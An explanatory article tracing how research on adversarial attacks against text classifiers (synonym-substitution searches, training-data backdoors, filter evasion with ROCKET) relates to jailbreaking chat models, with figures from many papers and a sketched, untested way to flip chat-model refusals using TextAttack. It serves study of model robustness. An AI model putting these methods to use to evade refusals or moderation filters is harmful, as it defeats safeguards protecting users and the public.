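# What language-model jailbreaking inherited from earlier research on textual attacks

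## Text classifiers, chat models and what counts as carrying over

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. People began posting jailbreaks on blogs and social media shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). By then researchers had long been attacking text classifiers, an older kind of language software. Attacks on spam filters go back to at least 2004, and research on fooling text models grew quickly from 2017. Researchers had learned to change a classifier's answers by swapping words and to plant hidden triggers in its training data. Some of that work went directly into the study of chat models. Other ideas reappeared there with no visible link to the earlier papers, and some disappeared.

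### How a text classifier works and how it fails

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Most of the classifiers attacked from 2017 on were neural networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes such a network as a function *f*<sub>θ</sub>: *X* → *Y*. Here *X* is the input, *Y* is the label, and θ is the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

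Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Because a network computes with numbers, each token has an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. The network combines the embeddings into a score for each label. During training, a loss function measures the gap between those scores and the correct label. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Training adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

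An attacker can reverse this calculation by holding the weights fixed and computing how the loss responds to changes in the input. This works almost directly on images, because a pixel can be made very slightly brighter. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why text is harder. A small step away from a word's embedding usually lands on a point that doesn't correspond to any word, and readers often notice a changed word even if they would never notice a changed pixel.

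An adversarial example is an input that someone builds on purpose to make a model fail. The attacker starts from an input *x* with the correct label *y* and looks for an altered input *x*′ such that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, where *f* is the model. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes a word-substitution attack, which changes a classifier's answer by replacing words with near-synonyms. In one example, a film review complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. The attack program changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the review's classification changed from negative to positive. To a human reader, the complaint is the same.

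Jin and colleagues state two conditions for success:

*F*(*X*<sub>adv</sub>) ≠ *F*(*X*) and Sim(*X*<sub>adv</sub>, *X*) ≥ ε

The label must change, and a measure of similarity between the new text and the old must stay above a threshold ε. The второй condition approximates mathematically the imperceptibility constraint, the rule that an altered text must keep its meaning and look normal to a reader. Without such a rule the task would be trivial, since anyone can turn a negative review into a positive one by writing that the film was wonderful. To test this approximation, Jin and colleagues showed human judges a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews. The judges' labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time.

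Every attack also has a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, such as Jin and colleagues', the attacker can only submit texts and read the answers, which in their case included the classifier's confidence scores. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts they count as successes.

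Unlike adversarial examples, data poisoning changes the model itself, because the attacker adds or alters training examples. One use of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) illustrates this with film reviews. The attacker takes some negative reviews, inserts into each an innocuous remark about having seen a 3D film the previous weekend, and relabels them as positive. A classifier trained on this data learns to associate the remark with positive reviews, so it classifies a scathing review that contains the remark as positive.

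The attacker needs the poisoned classifier *F*′ to give a chosen label *t* when the trigger *v* is added to a text *x*, so that *F*′(*x* + *v*) = *t*, and to agree with the clean classifier *F* on ordinary text, so that *F*′(*x*) = *F*(*x*). The second condition keeps the backdoor hidden from an owner who tests the classifier on normal reviews. In Dai and Chen's experiments with 10,000 training reviews, a poisoning rate of 1% was enough for a success rate of around 95%, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed within 2% of the unpoisoned model's.

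### From labels to answers

A classifier does one task. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, September 2021) described a way to train one model to do many, including classification. Wei and colleagues took a language model, a network that continues a text by predicting its next token, and rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as plain-language instructions. A collection of labelled film reviews became a series of questions about whether a review was positive or negative, and some templates reversed the task by asking the model to write a review. They then trained the model on these examples of instructions and good responses, a method they called instruction tuning. The tuned model answered everything in free text, so when they wanted a label from it they had to append a list of the permitted answers.

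*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 3.5% of the prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers asked for classification, while 45.6% asked for open-ended generation. The paper's own model, InstructGPT, was trained in three steps. It first learned to imitate responses that hired labelers had written. A second model then learned from the labelers' rankings to predict which responses people would prefer. Finally, InstructGPT was trained to produce responses that the second model scored highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

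Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked, even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size that had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers left training it to refuse for later work, so in March 2022 the model had little resistance for a jailbreak to overcome.

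ChatGPT came eight months later. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods on conversational data. OpenAI said the model could "reject inappropriate requests" but acknowledged that it would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. Such training, which teaches a chat model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful, is called refusal training.

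Refusal training gives a chat model something like a classifier. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe it as a binary decision about the user's prompt, where the model either complies fully or declines outright. Seen that way, a jailbreak resembles an adversarial example that flips "refuse" to "comply". The boundary can also be about as brittle as a classifier's. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, show the company's o3 model giving full technical details when a question is worded neutrally, but refusing when exactly the same information is requested in a more suspicious tone.

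The likeness weakened in 2025, when OpenAI replaced the binary rule for GPT-5 with what it calls safe-completions. Each response to a safety-related prompt gets a reward *r* = *h* · *s*, where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is, while a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can score well. The model still refuses plainly malicious requests. But training now focuses more on what the model writes than on what the user seems to intend, and an attacker with a borderline request no longer has a single yes-or-no decision to flip.

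### The two problems side by side

| | Attack on a text classifier | Jailbreak of a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | Text that the developer trained the model not to produce |
| Permitted changes | Small edits that keep the meaning and look normal | Anything the user can type |
| Form of the output | One label from a fixed list | Free text of any length |
| Test of success | Compare the label with the correct one | Judge whether the answer is harmful |

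The two problems differ most in the row on permitted changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why with an example from image classification in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on attacks has become harder to do well. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the correct answer changes with the picture. The attacker therefore has to stay close to the original image. A chat model's developer, by contrast, wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original text to stay close to and no natural limit on what to change.

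In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) also conclude that an attack on a chatbot does not have to be stealthy, because a malicious user who wants forbidden text is the only person reading the conversation. They note one restriction that was absent from classifier research. The chat application wraps each message in special markers that show who is speaking, and the user cannot change these markers or the earlier turns. As a result, markers always separate the attacker's text from the model's reply.

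Free text also makes success harder to measure, because people can disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful, whereas a simple program can count wrong labels. Rando and colleagues see a similar change in backdoors. The payload, which is what a backdoored model does when its trigger appears, used to be a label. In a chat model it is a behaviour, such as producing harmful content or spreading misinformation, and often one that the developer later trains the model to avoid.

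Rando and colleagues report the view that the newer problem is easier, because "never give instructions for explosives" is a simpler rule than "call this guacamole if and only if it is guacamole". They reply that "never" is difficult even to define, since an attacker can break a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. They also grant that researchers could have kept a limit on attacks, for example by studying only jailbreaks of a fixed length, and mostly chose not to. The new systems therefore only partly explain the loss of the old constraint.

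The main publications and releases from 2017 to 2023 fall in this order:

- 2017: Jia and Liang, attack on question answering; Ebrahimi and colleagues, HotFlip
- 2018: Alzantot and colleagues, word substitution
- 2019: Dai and Chen, text backdoor; Jin and colleagues, TextFooler; Wallace and colleagues, universal triggers
- 2021: Guo and colleagues, GBDA; Wei and colleagues, instruction tuning
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT; OpenAI, ChatGPT
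- 2023: Jones and colleagues, ARCA; Carlini and colleagues, attacks on chat models; Zou and colleagues, automated jailbreaks

### Three senses of carrying over

"Carrying over" can mean at least three different things, and each requires different evidence, so that list alone doesn't show that one item led to the next.

The strictest sense of carrying over is inheritance, where later researchers reuse a method and cite its source. Dai and Chen's backdoor descends from image research in this way. They cite Gu and colleagues, who had used a single white pixel in the corner of a picture to trigger the misreading of handwritten digits, and they replaced the pixel with a sentence. Carlini and colleagues' use of the ARCA and GBDA attacks, listed above, against chat models also counts as inheritance, even though both attacks largely failed there.

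Rediscovery means reaching an old idea independently. The first ChatGPT jailbreaks are natural candidates, since many came from users posting informally, but they are hard to classify because social media posts have no reference lists. The lack of citations therefore doesn't show whether the writer had read earlier research.

Some researchers also moved from classifiers to language models. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr first published on the robustness of classifiers, and both later co-wrote the 2023 paper on chat models and Rando and colleagues' position paper. Such researchers may bring a standard of proof or a habit of suspicion rather than a particular algorithm. These need not come from work on text; Carlini's best-known early attacks were on image classifiers.

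Resemblance alone does not show whether one attack was derived from another. Two groups who both want to make a neural network fail, and who both have its gradients, will probably each think of using them. Two text attacks may also look alike because both borrowed from image research. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) makes a typical claim of descent. It states that jailbreaking "traces its roots" to adversarial examples, citing papers from 2014 and 2015, and goes on to text attacks dating back to 2005. That may well be true, but the order of the papers' dates does not show that the later work drew on the earlier work.

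*Wild Patterns* (2017) corrected many researchers' belief that the study of attacks on machine learning began in 2014, with the discovery of adversarial examples for deep networks. It pointed to work from 2004, a dedicated workshop in 2007 and a workshop series that had reached its tenth edition. These dates settled who came first, but they cannot show on their own whether the people working in 2014 had learned anything from the earlier research.

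Citations can be better evidence of inheritance, depending on how they are used. A reference beside an equation or an algorithm, with a statement of what the new work changed, is good evidence. The same reference in a long background list shows only that someone knew of the paper by the time of writing. Shared code is stronger evidence still, because it does not arise by coincidence. Jin and colleagues released their code, so later reuse of it can be detectable. Shared authors show that the earlier work was known, but not which part of it mattered.

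Researchers can also leave evidence that they dropped an idea. Carlini and colleagues cite the older text attacks and then state that a malicious user has no need of stealth, so they knew of the earlier stealth constraint and set it aside. Rediscovery is the hardest to establish, because a missing citation may mean that the researchers worked independently, forgot the earlier work or kept their reference list short. Establishing it requires further evidence, such as the researchers' own account of how they reached the idea, or two dates so close together that neither group could have read the other's work.

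## Replacing words without changing the meaning

A word-substitution attack searches through altered versions of a text for one that the classifier mislabels. Its designer must decide which words may replace each original word, what rules the altered text must obey, and in what order to test the possibilities.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write the set of permitted texts as

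*S*(*x*) = { *T*(*x*) : *C*<sub>j</sub>(*x*, *T*(*x*)) holds for every *j* }

*T*(*x*) is the text after some replacements, and each *C*<sub>j</sub> is a rule, for example that only a noun may replace a noun. While making replacements, the attack program scores each altered text *x*′ by 1 − *F*<sub>y</sub>(*x*′), where *F*<sub>y</sub> is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label *y*. A replacement that lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.7 brings the attack closer to success, although the classifier still chooses the correct label.

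Testing every combination of substitutes is impossible. If a text has *n* words and each has *k* substitutes, there are (*k* + 1)<sup>n</sup> − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, that is about 12 billion billion. Four attacks published between 2018 and 2020 show the main ways of searching a small part of these versions. All four are black-box and use the classifier's confidence scores.

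### Genetic search

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Their program starts with 60 copies of a text and replaces one randomly chosen word in each. To find a replacement, it first looks up the eight words with the closest embeddings. Ordinary embeddings put "good" close to "bad" because the two words appear in similar contexts. The researchers therefore used "counter-fitted" embeddings, which bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A language model then narrows the eight words to the four that best fit the surrounding text, and the program keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

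The program then picks pairs of altered texts as parents, favouring those closest to fooling the classifier. It combines the two into a new text by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, then makes one more replacement. It repeats this process for up to 20 generations.

Alzantot and colleagues mainly attacked an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. It classified film reviews from the website IMDB with 90% accuracy. The attack changed the label of 97% of the reviews that the network had classified correctly, replacing 14.7% of their words on average. Without the breeding, the same replacement step succeeded on only 52%. They also attacked a model trained on SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate there was lower, at 70%, because the sentences were only about nine words long and had fewer places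 to make a change. Twenty volunteers read the altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

### Ranking the words first

Breeding takes many queries, and most of them go on words that hardly affect the label. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, first measures how much each word matters. The program deletes one word *w*<sub>i</sub> at a time and records how far the score for the correct label *Y* falls:

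*I*<sub>i</sub> = *F*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) − *F*<sub>Y</sub>(*X* without *w*<sub>i</sub>)

If the deletion itself changes the label, the program adds the amount by which the new label's score rose.

In this invented example, a classifier gives the restaurant review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" a score of 0.96 for "negative".

| Word deleted | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
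| rude | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| cold | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| waiter | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| soup | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The program also deletes "the", "was" and "and", but drops such words from the ranking because replacing them would damage the grammar. It starts by replacing "rude". Suppose "impolite" brings the score to 0.78, "discourteous" to 0.71 and "brusque" to 0.64. None of these changes the label, so the program keeps "brusque" and moves on to "cold". With "brusque" in place, "chilly" gives 0.55 and "cool" gives 0.43, which changes the label to positive. A diner would still read "The soup was cool and the waiter was brusque" as a complaint. The attack took 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the replacements.

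The real program starts with up to 50 synonyms per word, taken from the same counter-fitted embeddings that Alzantot and colleagues used, and keeps those with the right part of speech. It then uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, to check that the new sentence is close enough to the original. If several replacements change the label, the program uses the one that changes the sentence least by this measure.

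Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers commonly trained further as a classifier. The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, using 1,134 queries per review. On MR, a set of shorter film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. When the researchers replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from TextFooler's ranking of the words. The checks on grammar and meaning sometimes failed, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

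### Replacements from a language model

A synonym list gives the same replacements for a word in every sentence, which is how "testify" could replace "shows". In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) addressed this by using BERT to generate the replacements. BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, so its suggestions depend on the whole sentence.

Their program ranks words much as TextFooler does, except that it replaces each word with a blank marker instead of deleting it. It then runs the original sentence through BERT once and takes the most probable words at each position. The original word stays visible in this step because, if the program hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could suggest "dog" as readily as a word close in meaning to "cat". BERT also does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the program filters out antonyms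 with a dictionary.

This attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, fewer than half as many as TextFooler needed. It also changed fewer of the words, 4.4% compared with TextFooler's 6.1%. People did not always agree that the meaning had survived. Human judges labelled 91% of the original film reviews correctly and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, a dataset like SNLI but with more varied styles of writing, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. In some of the attack's apparent successes on MNLI, the right answer had probably changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements BERT suggests can be antonyms or unrelated words.

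### Replacements from a dictionary of meanings

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) takes its replacement words from HowNet, a hand-built dictionary that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they have the same part of speech and at least one sense of each has the same sememes. This method gave an average of 11 to 14 substitutes per word, compared with about three for the older methods tested.

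HowNet provides more substitutes than the English dictionary WordNet because it uses a looser standard of similarity. For the word "pie" in a sentence about a broken pie dish, WordNet had no synonyms, while HowNet had more than 60 substitutes, including "cake", "ham" and "popcorn". Replacing "pie" with "ham" changes the meaning of the sentence but not its sentiment, so the correct label for a sentiment classifier stays the same.

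Zang and colleagues searched this larger space with particle swarm optimization, a method modelled on flocking birds. The program keeps a swarm of 60 altered texts and records the best version of each, as well as the best version found by the whole swarm. In each round, a text may copy some words from its own best version and some from the swarm's best. Over the search, the probability of copying from its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability of copying from the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the program explores widely at first and converges later. It also makes random replacements with probability max(0, 1 − 2*E*/*D*), where *E* is the number of words already changed and *D* is the length of the text, so these replacements stop once half the words differ from the original.

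The attack succeeded against BERT on 98.7% of the IMDB reviews that the model had classified correctly, and on 78.9% of the SNLI examples. In a separate test on single sentences from film reviews, human judges gave 72% of the altered sentences their original label, compared with 90% of the unaltered ones.

### Word lists against search methods

BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews before the attacks was about 91%.

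| Attack | Source of replacements | Search | Result on IMDB reviews | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Counter-fitted embeddings | Genetic | Accuracy of 45.7%, on 50 reviews only | 6,493 |
| Jin and colleagues | Counter-fitted embeddings | Importance ranking | Accuracy of 13.6% | 1,134 |
| Li and colleagues | BERT's predictions | Importance ranking | Accuracy of 11.4% | 454 |
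| Zang and colleagues | HowNet | Particle swarm | 98.7% of correct answers changed | 2,039 on MR and 62,346 on Yelp, as measured by Yoo and colleagues |

These rows do not show which search method is best, because each attack also has its own word list and rules. Yoo and colleagues complain that researchers across the field would propose a new search method together with a new set of permitted texts, then credit the search for the higher success rate.

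When Yoo and colleagues held the permitted texts fixed, the search method mattered less than the earlier papers had suggested. Particle swarm's success rate was on average only 1.2% higher than that of beam search, a simpler method that keeps the few best altered texts at each step. Particle swarm also needed about six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm often did worse than greedy search, which makes the best available replacement each time.

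The word list mattered far more than the search method. In attacks on BERT with restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, particle swarm search succeeded 96.6% of the time with HowNet's words but only 47.2% with words from counter-fitted embeddings. Even replacing words in random order succeeded 72.3% of the time with HowNet's list, more often than any search method did with the stricter counter-fitted list. A high success rate may therefore reflect how loosely the attacker defines "the same meaning" as much as the classifier's weakness.

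The model that checks whether a changed sentence keeps its meaning can also make mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the example of "Two men are sitting down" becoming "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder scored the pair at 0.93 for similarity, high enough to count as a valid attack, even though the classifier was right to change its answer. In Morris's experiments, such cases were less than half as common as errors by the classifier. But in an earlier re-evaluation that the paper cites, people judged that only around 65% of the examples from TextFooler and the genetic attack kept their meaning.

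### Two toolkits

Comparisons like these became practical when researchers put the attacks into shared software. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a toolkit that builds every attack from four parts:

- a goal function, which decides whether the attack has succeeded
- constraints, which decide whether an altered text is permitted
- a transformation, which generates possible replacements
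- a search method, which decides what to test next

The first release reproduced 16 published attacks in this form, including all four described above. Di Jin, the first author of the TextFooler paper, also co-wrote the toolkit. Described in this form, most new attacks are old ones with one or two parts changed. BERT-Attack, for instance, uses TextFooler's search method and sentence check with a new source of replacements. A user can also attack a translation system by giving TextFooler a new goal function and keeping its other three parts.

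The Tsinghua group released a rival toolkit, OpenAttack, described by Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2021). Its range is wider, with attacks on characters and whole sentences as well as words, and its documentation lists support for English and Chinese. Some of its attacks use only the model's final label, and others don't query the model at all. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes a tool for attacking Tibetan-language models, calls TextAttack's design more rigorous and OpenAttack's more flexible.

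Both toolkits kept the older attacks in use. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition to fool text classifiers, used both toolkits and included BERT-Attack among its methods. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) adapted Zang and colleagues' particle swarm search to a new kind of replacement.

### Chat models as classifiers

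People now often use chat models as classifiers by asking for a label in plain language. The older attacks do not apply directly, because many commercial models return only text, with no confidence scores to guide the search. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, got round this by asking the model how confident it was. They had it guess the label several times and rate its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest", then combined the ratings into a rough probability for each label. The program kept a synonym if substituting it lowered the probability of the current answer.

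The attack replaced at most five randomly chosen words with synonyms found using counter-fitted embeddings. Formento and colleagues tested it on the instruction-tuned models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Llama's accuracy, before and after | Mistral's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 90.6%, 72.7% | 87.9%, 71.8% |
| Topic of news stories | 61.6%, 43.1% | 66.0%, 40.8% |
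| Yes-or-no questions that need reasoning | 60.2%, 32.7% | 59.9%, 36.2% |

These drops in accuracy are much smaller than BERT's, but the attack made only about 9 to 43 queries per text on average, against hundreds or thousands for the attacks on BERT, and worked from much cruder feedback. The smaller drops therefore don't show that the newer models are more robust. The attack did best on the yes-or-no questions, where both models were right only about 60% of the time before the attack. Some of the altered texts are also poor English. In one film review, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", and the model's label changed from positive to negative.

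Work on older classifiers has also continued. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) built a new genetic attack inside TextAttack and tested it on BERT and two simpler networks. It reduced BERT's accuracy on the short MR reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, using about 133 queries per review. This is not clearly better than TextFooler, which in 2019 reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.5% on the same dataset while changing fewer words. Singh and colleagues did not include TextFooler in their comparison.

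Formento and colleagues took their similarity threshold from earlier attacks such as TextFooler, and Singh and colleagues wrote their attack using TextAttack's code. Both attacks inherit directly from earlier work, but the attacker's goal is still a wrong label.

### Why a refusal is a different target

A synonym swap works on a sentiment classifier because the classifier has come to depend on particular words, while the correct label depends on what the review means. The swap must preserve that meaning to be a fair test of the classifier. But if a chat model refuses a request because of what the user is asking for, a swap that preserves meaning, such as "demonstrate" for "show", also preserves the reason to refuse.

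Someone attempting a jailbreak doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original text. Genetic search reappeared in jailbreaking, but as a way to evolve whole prompts. Refusals also give the search little guidance, since two nearly identical refusals don't show which request came closer to succeeding. Even if replacing a word prevents a refusal, the attacker still needs a useful answer.

This argument rests on how the two problems are set up rather than on experiments, and it assumes that refusals depend more on meaning than on wording. There is some evidence against that assumption. In Yuan and colleagues' example, whether the o3 model answered depended on the tone of the question, though this is not quite a synonym swap because a change of tone can also change what the request suggests about the person making it. Formento and colleagues provide more direct evidence by showing that instruction-tuned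 chat models can change their answers when only synonyms change, and refusal training adjusts the same kind of network. If refusals behave like those answers, synonym swaps should get borderline requests answered more easily than plainly malicious ones, just as they most easily disrupted answers to the questions that were hardest for the models.

Formento and colleagues suggest that asking a model for its confidence could also help jailbreak it, but they did not test this. With TextAttack, a researcher could test whether replacing words overcomes a chat model's refusals by keeping TextFooler's synonyms, constraints and search, and changing its goal function to check whether the model complied. If many refused requests then succeeded, and human readers agreed that their meaning had not changed, the refusals would depend on wording much as the old classifiers' labels did.

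## Whether the attacker must go unnoticed

The imperceptibility constraint came to text from research on images. In a photograph of a cat, one limit on how far the pixels may change keeps the picture looking the same, looking natural and recognizable as a cat. In text, a change can preserve one of these properties without the others, and the reasons for wanting each property differ.

### Four requirements in one rule

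The restaurant review "The staff were not helpful", for example, has the correct label "negative". Each of these invented alterations to it meets some requirements and fails others.

| Altered text | Looks similar | Keeps the meaning | Reads fluently | Keeps the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff were now helpful | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The staff were not honest | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
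| The staff were not hlepful | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody working there lifted a finger for us | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attack program tests too many candidates for people to check each one, so it uses a measurement instead, as TextFooler does with its similarity threshold. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls such a measurement a "proxy distance". The measurement chosen determines which requirements the attack meets. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), earlier attacks limited only visible change, for example by counting edits, while later ones such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack tried to measure change in meaning. For fluency, researchers often use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. No such formula exists for the correct label, because a program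 that could always compute it would be a perfect classifier.

### Why an attack on a classifier needs a limit

Let *y*(*x*) be the label a careful reader would give text *x*. A classifier *f* makes a mistake on the altered text *x*′ when *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*′). But the attack program has only the original text's label, so it checks whether *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*). The two tests are guaranteed to agree only if the correct label has stayed the same. Without a limit on changes, the program could turn "not helpful" into "now helpful" and count the classifier's correct change of label as a success.

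Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that few of the attacks they reviewed were designed to preserve the correct label, which they call the "should-be" output.

This reasoning doesn't require the text to look normal, since a misspelled complaint is still a complaint. Fluency and visual similarity matter only if a person or program is checking for tampering. Zhang and colleagues assumed that this was usually the case. They argued that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words, so attacks that produce them would be hard to use against a real system.

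*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already questioned that assumption for machine learning in general. Many papers had implied that less noticeable changes were a greater security risk, and the 2018 paper questioned how relevant and realistic such attacks were.

### What readers noticed

Most early checks with human readers involved very few people. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) report in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that two people judged TextFooler's output, three judged BERT-Attack's, and three judged that of Zang and colleagues' particle swarm attack. For their own study, they recruited 378 people and ran nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews, using texts of up to 50 words.

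Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five unaltered ones, and never both versions of the same text. For each text they chose a sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was and said whether a computer had altered it.

| | Unaltered texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the dataset's label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Readers suspected a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |
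| Average clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

Participants picked out 45% of the changed words in texts they suspected, and 52% when the researchers told them how many words had changed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that readers gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original. But readers also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points.

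The attacks also differed greatly in how often readers labelled their texts correctly. Readers did so for 86% of TextFooler's texts, which was not significantly worse than for unaltered texts. The figure was 71% for BERT-Attack and 64% for the particle swarm attack. For BAE and CLARE, which like BERT-Attack take replacements from a language model, it was 55%, little better than guessing between two labels. Although TextFooler's texts usually kept the correct label, readers still found 62% of them suspicious.

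The levels of suspicion may not carry over to ordinary reading. The researchers told participants in the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some words, which probably made them more watchful. They also balanced the sample across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, instead of using the mix that the attacks produce.

How often an attacked text keeps its correct label also depends on the task. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, reports that crowd workers found the original label preserved in 81% of texts from abuse datasets but only 51% of those from sentiment datasets. Even so, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) write in *TaeBench* that attacks on toxic-language filters often produce invalid or ambiguous texts.

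### The objection from Tsinghua

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* argued that subtlety was often the wrong aim, so such results did not always call for subtler attacks. Chen, Gao and colleagues posted it on 19 October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They were partly criticising their own work, because three of them, Fanchao Qi, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun, had also co-written the particle swarm attack paper.

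Their main example is a person who wants to get an abusive message past a moderation filter. The message can look strange as long as the filter passes it and the recipient understands the abuse. The filter reveals only whether it has passed or blocked a message, not the confidence scores that most published attacks needed. Few people who post abuse would make hundreds of queries or consult a dictionary of sememes.

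Chen and colleagues did not reject small changes for every purpose. Researchers also use adversarial examples to evaluate models, to explain their decisions and to create extra training data, and for training data the quality of the text matters. For security research, they ranked the attacker's goals:

- **First priority:** fooling the filter, preserving the malicious meaning and making few queries
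- **Second priority:** making small changes and producing fluent text

They acknowledged that spam and fake news may work better when they read naturally.

Chen and colleagues also objected to the tasks used to test attacks. Most earlier papers used film reviews, news topics or sentence pairs, where a real attacker would have little to gain. They therefore assembled Advbench, a collection of ten existing labelled datasets, two for each of five tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake reviews, abusive language, spam and sensitive information.

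Their own attack, ROCKET, imitates how ordinary users evade filters. It pads a message with harmless words common in permitted messages, then makes random spelling and spacing changes until the filter lets the message through or the program reaches a limit. It needs no synonym list, language model or gradients.

The researchers trained a BERT classifier on each dataset and let every attack see only its decisions. These six datasets show the range of results:

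| Dataset | TextFooler's success rate | BERT-Attack's success rate and queries | ROCKET's success rate and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets | 10.4% | 56.8%, 139 | 72.4%, 19 |
| Abusive Wikipedia comments | 12.5% | 40.4%, 451 | 64.2%, 79 |
| Computer-generated reviews | 18.2% | 94.6%, 401 | 97.2%, 37 |
| Sensitive company emails | 17.4% | 92.4%, 306 | 82.0%, 53 |
| Satirical news | 2.9% | 30.6%, 5,102 | 4.4%, 324 |
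| Spam emails | 0.1% | 1.4%, 2,955 | 6.5%, 57 |

ROCKET and BERT-Attack each had the higher success rate on five of the ten datasets, but BERT-Attack needed about 6 to 72 times as many queries. No attack did well against the spam filters.

The success rates also don't show whether the altered texts were still abusive. Three annotators scored samples of them from 0, if no abuse remained, to 2, if it remained fully intact. The crude attack, ROCKET, averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and the subtler BERT-Attack 0.35. Most of the BERT-Attack texts in the sample were therefore no longer abusive, so their correct label had changed and a filter would be right to pass them.

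ROCKET also showed that text can score as fluent even when it would look abnormal to readers. Its altered tweets had lower perplexity than the originals. This surprised Chen and colleagues, who suspected the reason was that language models had learned from a lot of informal writing. Repetition is a simpler explanation, since ROCKET added up to 180 copies of one word to each tweet, and a language model easily predicts another copy of a word it has just seen many times.

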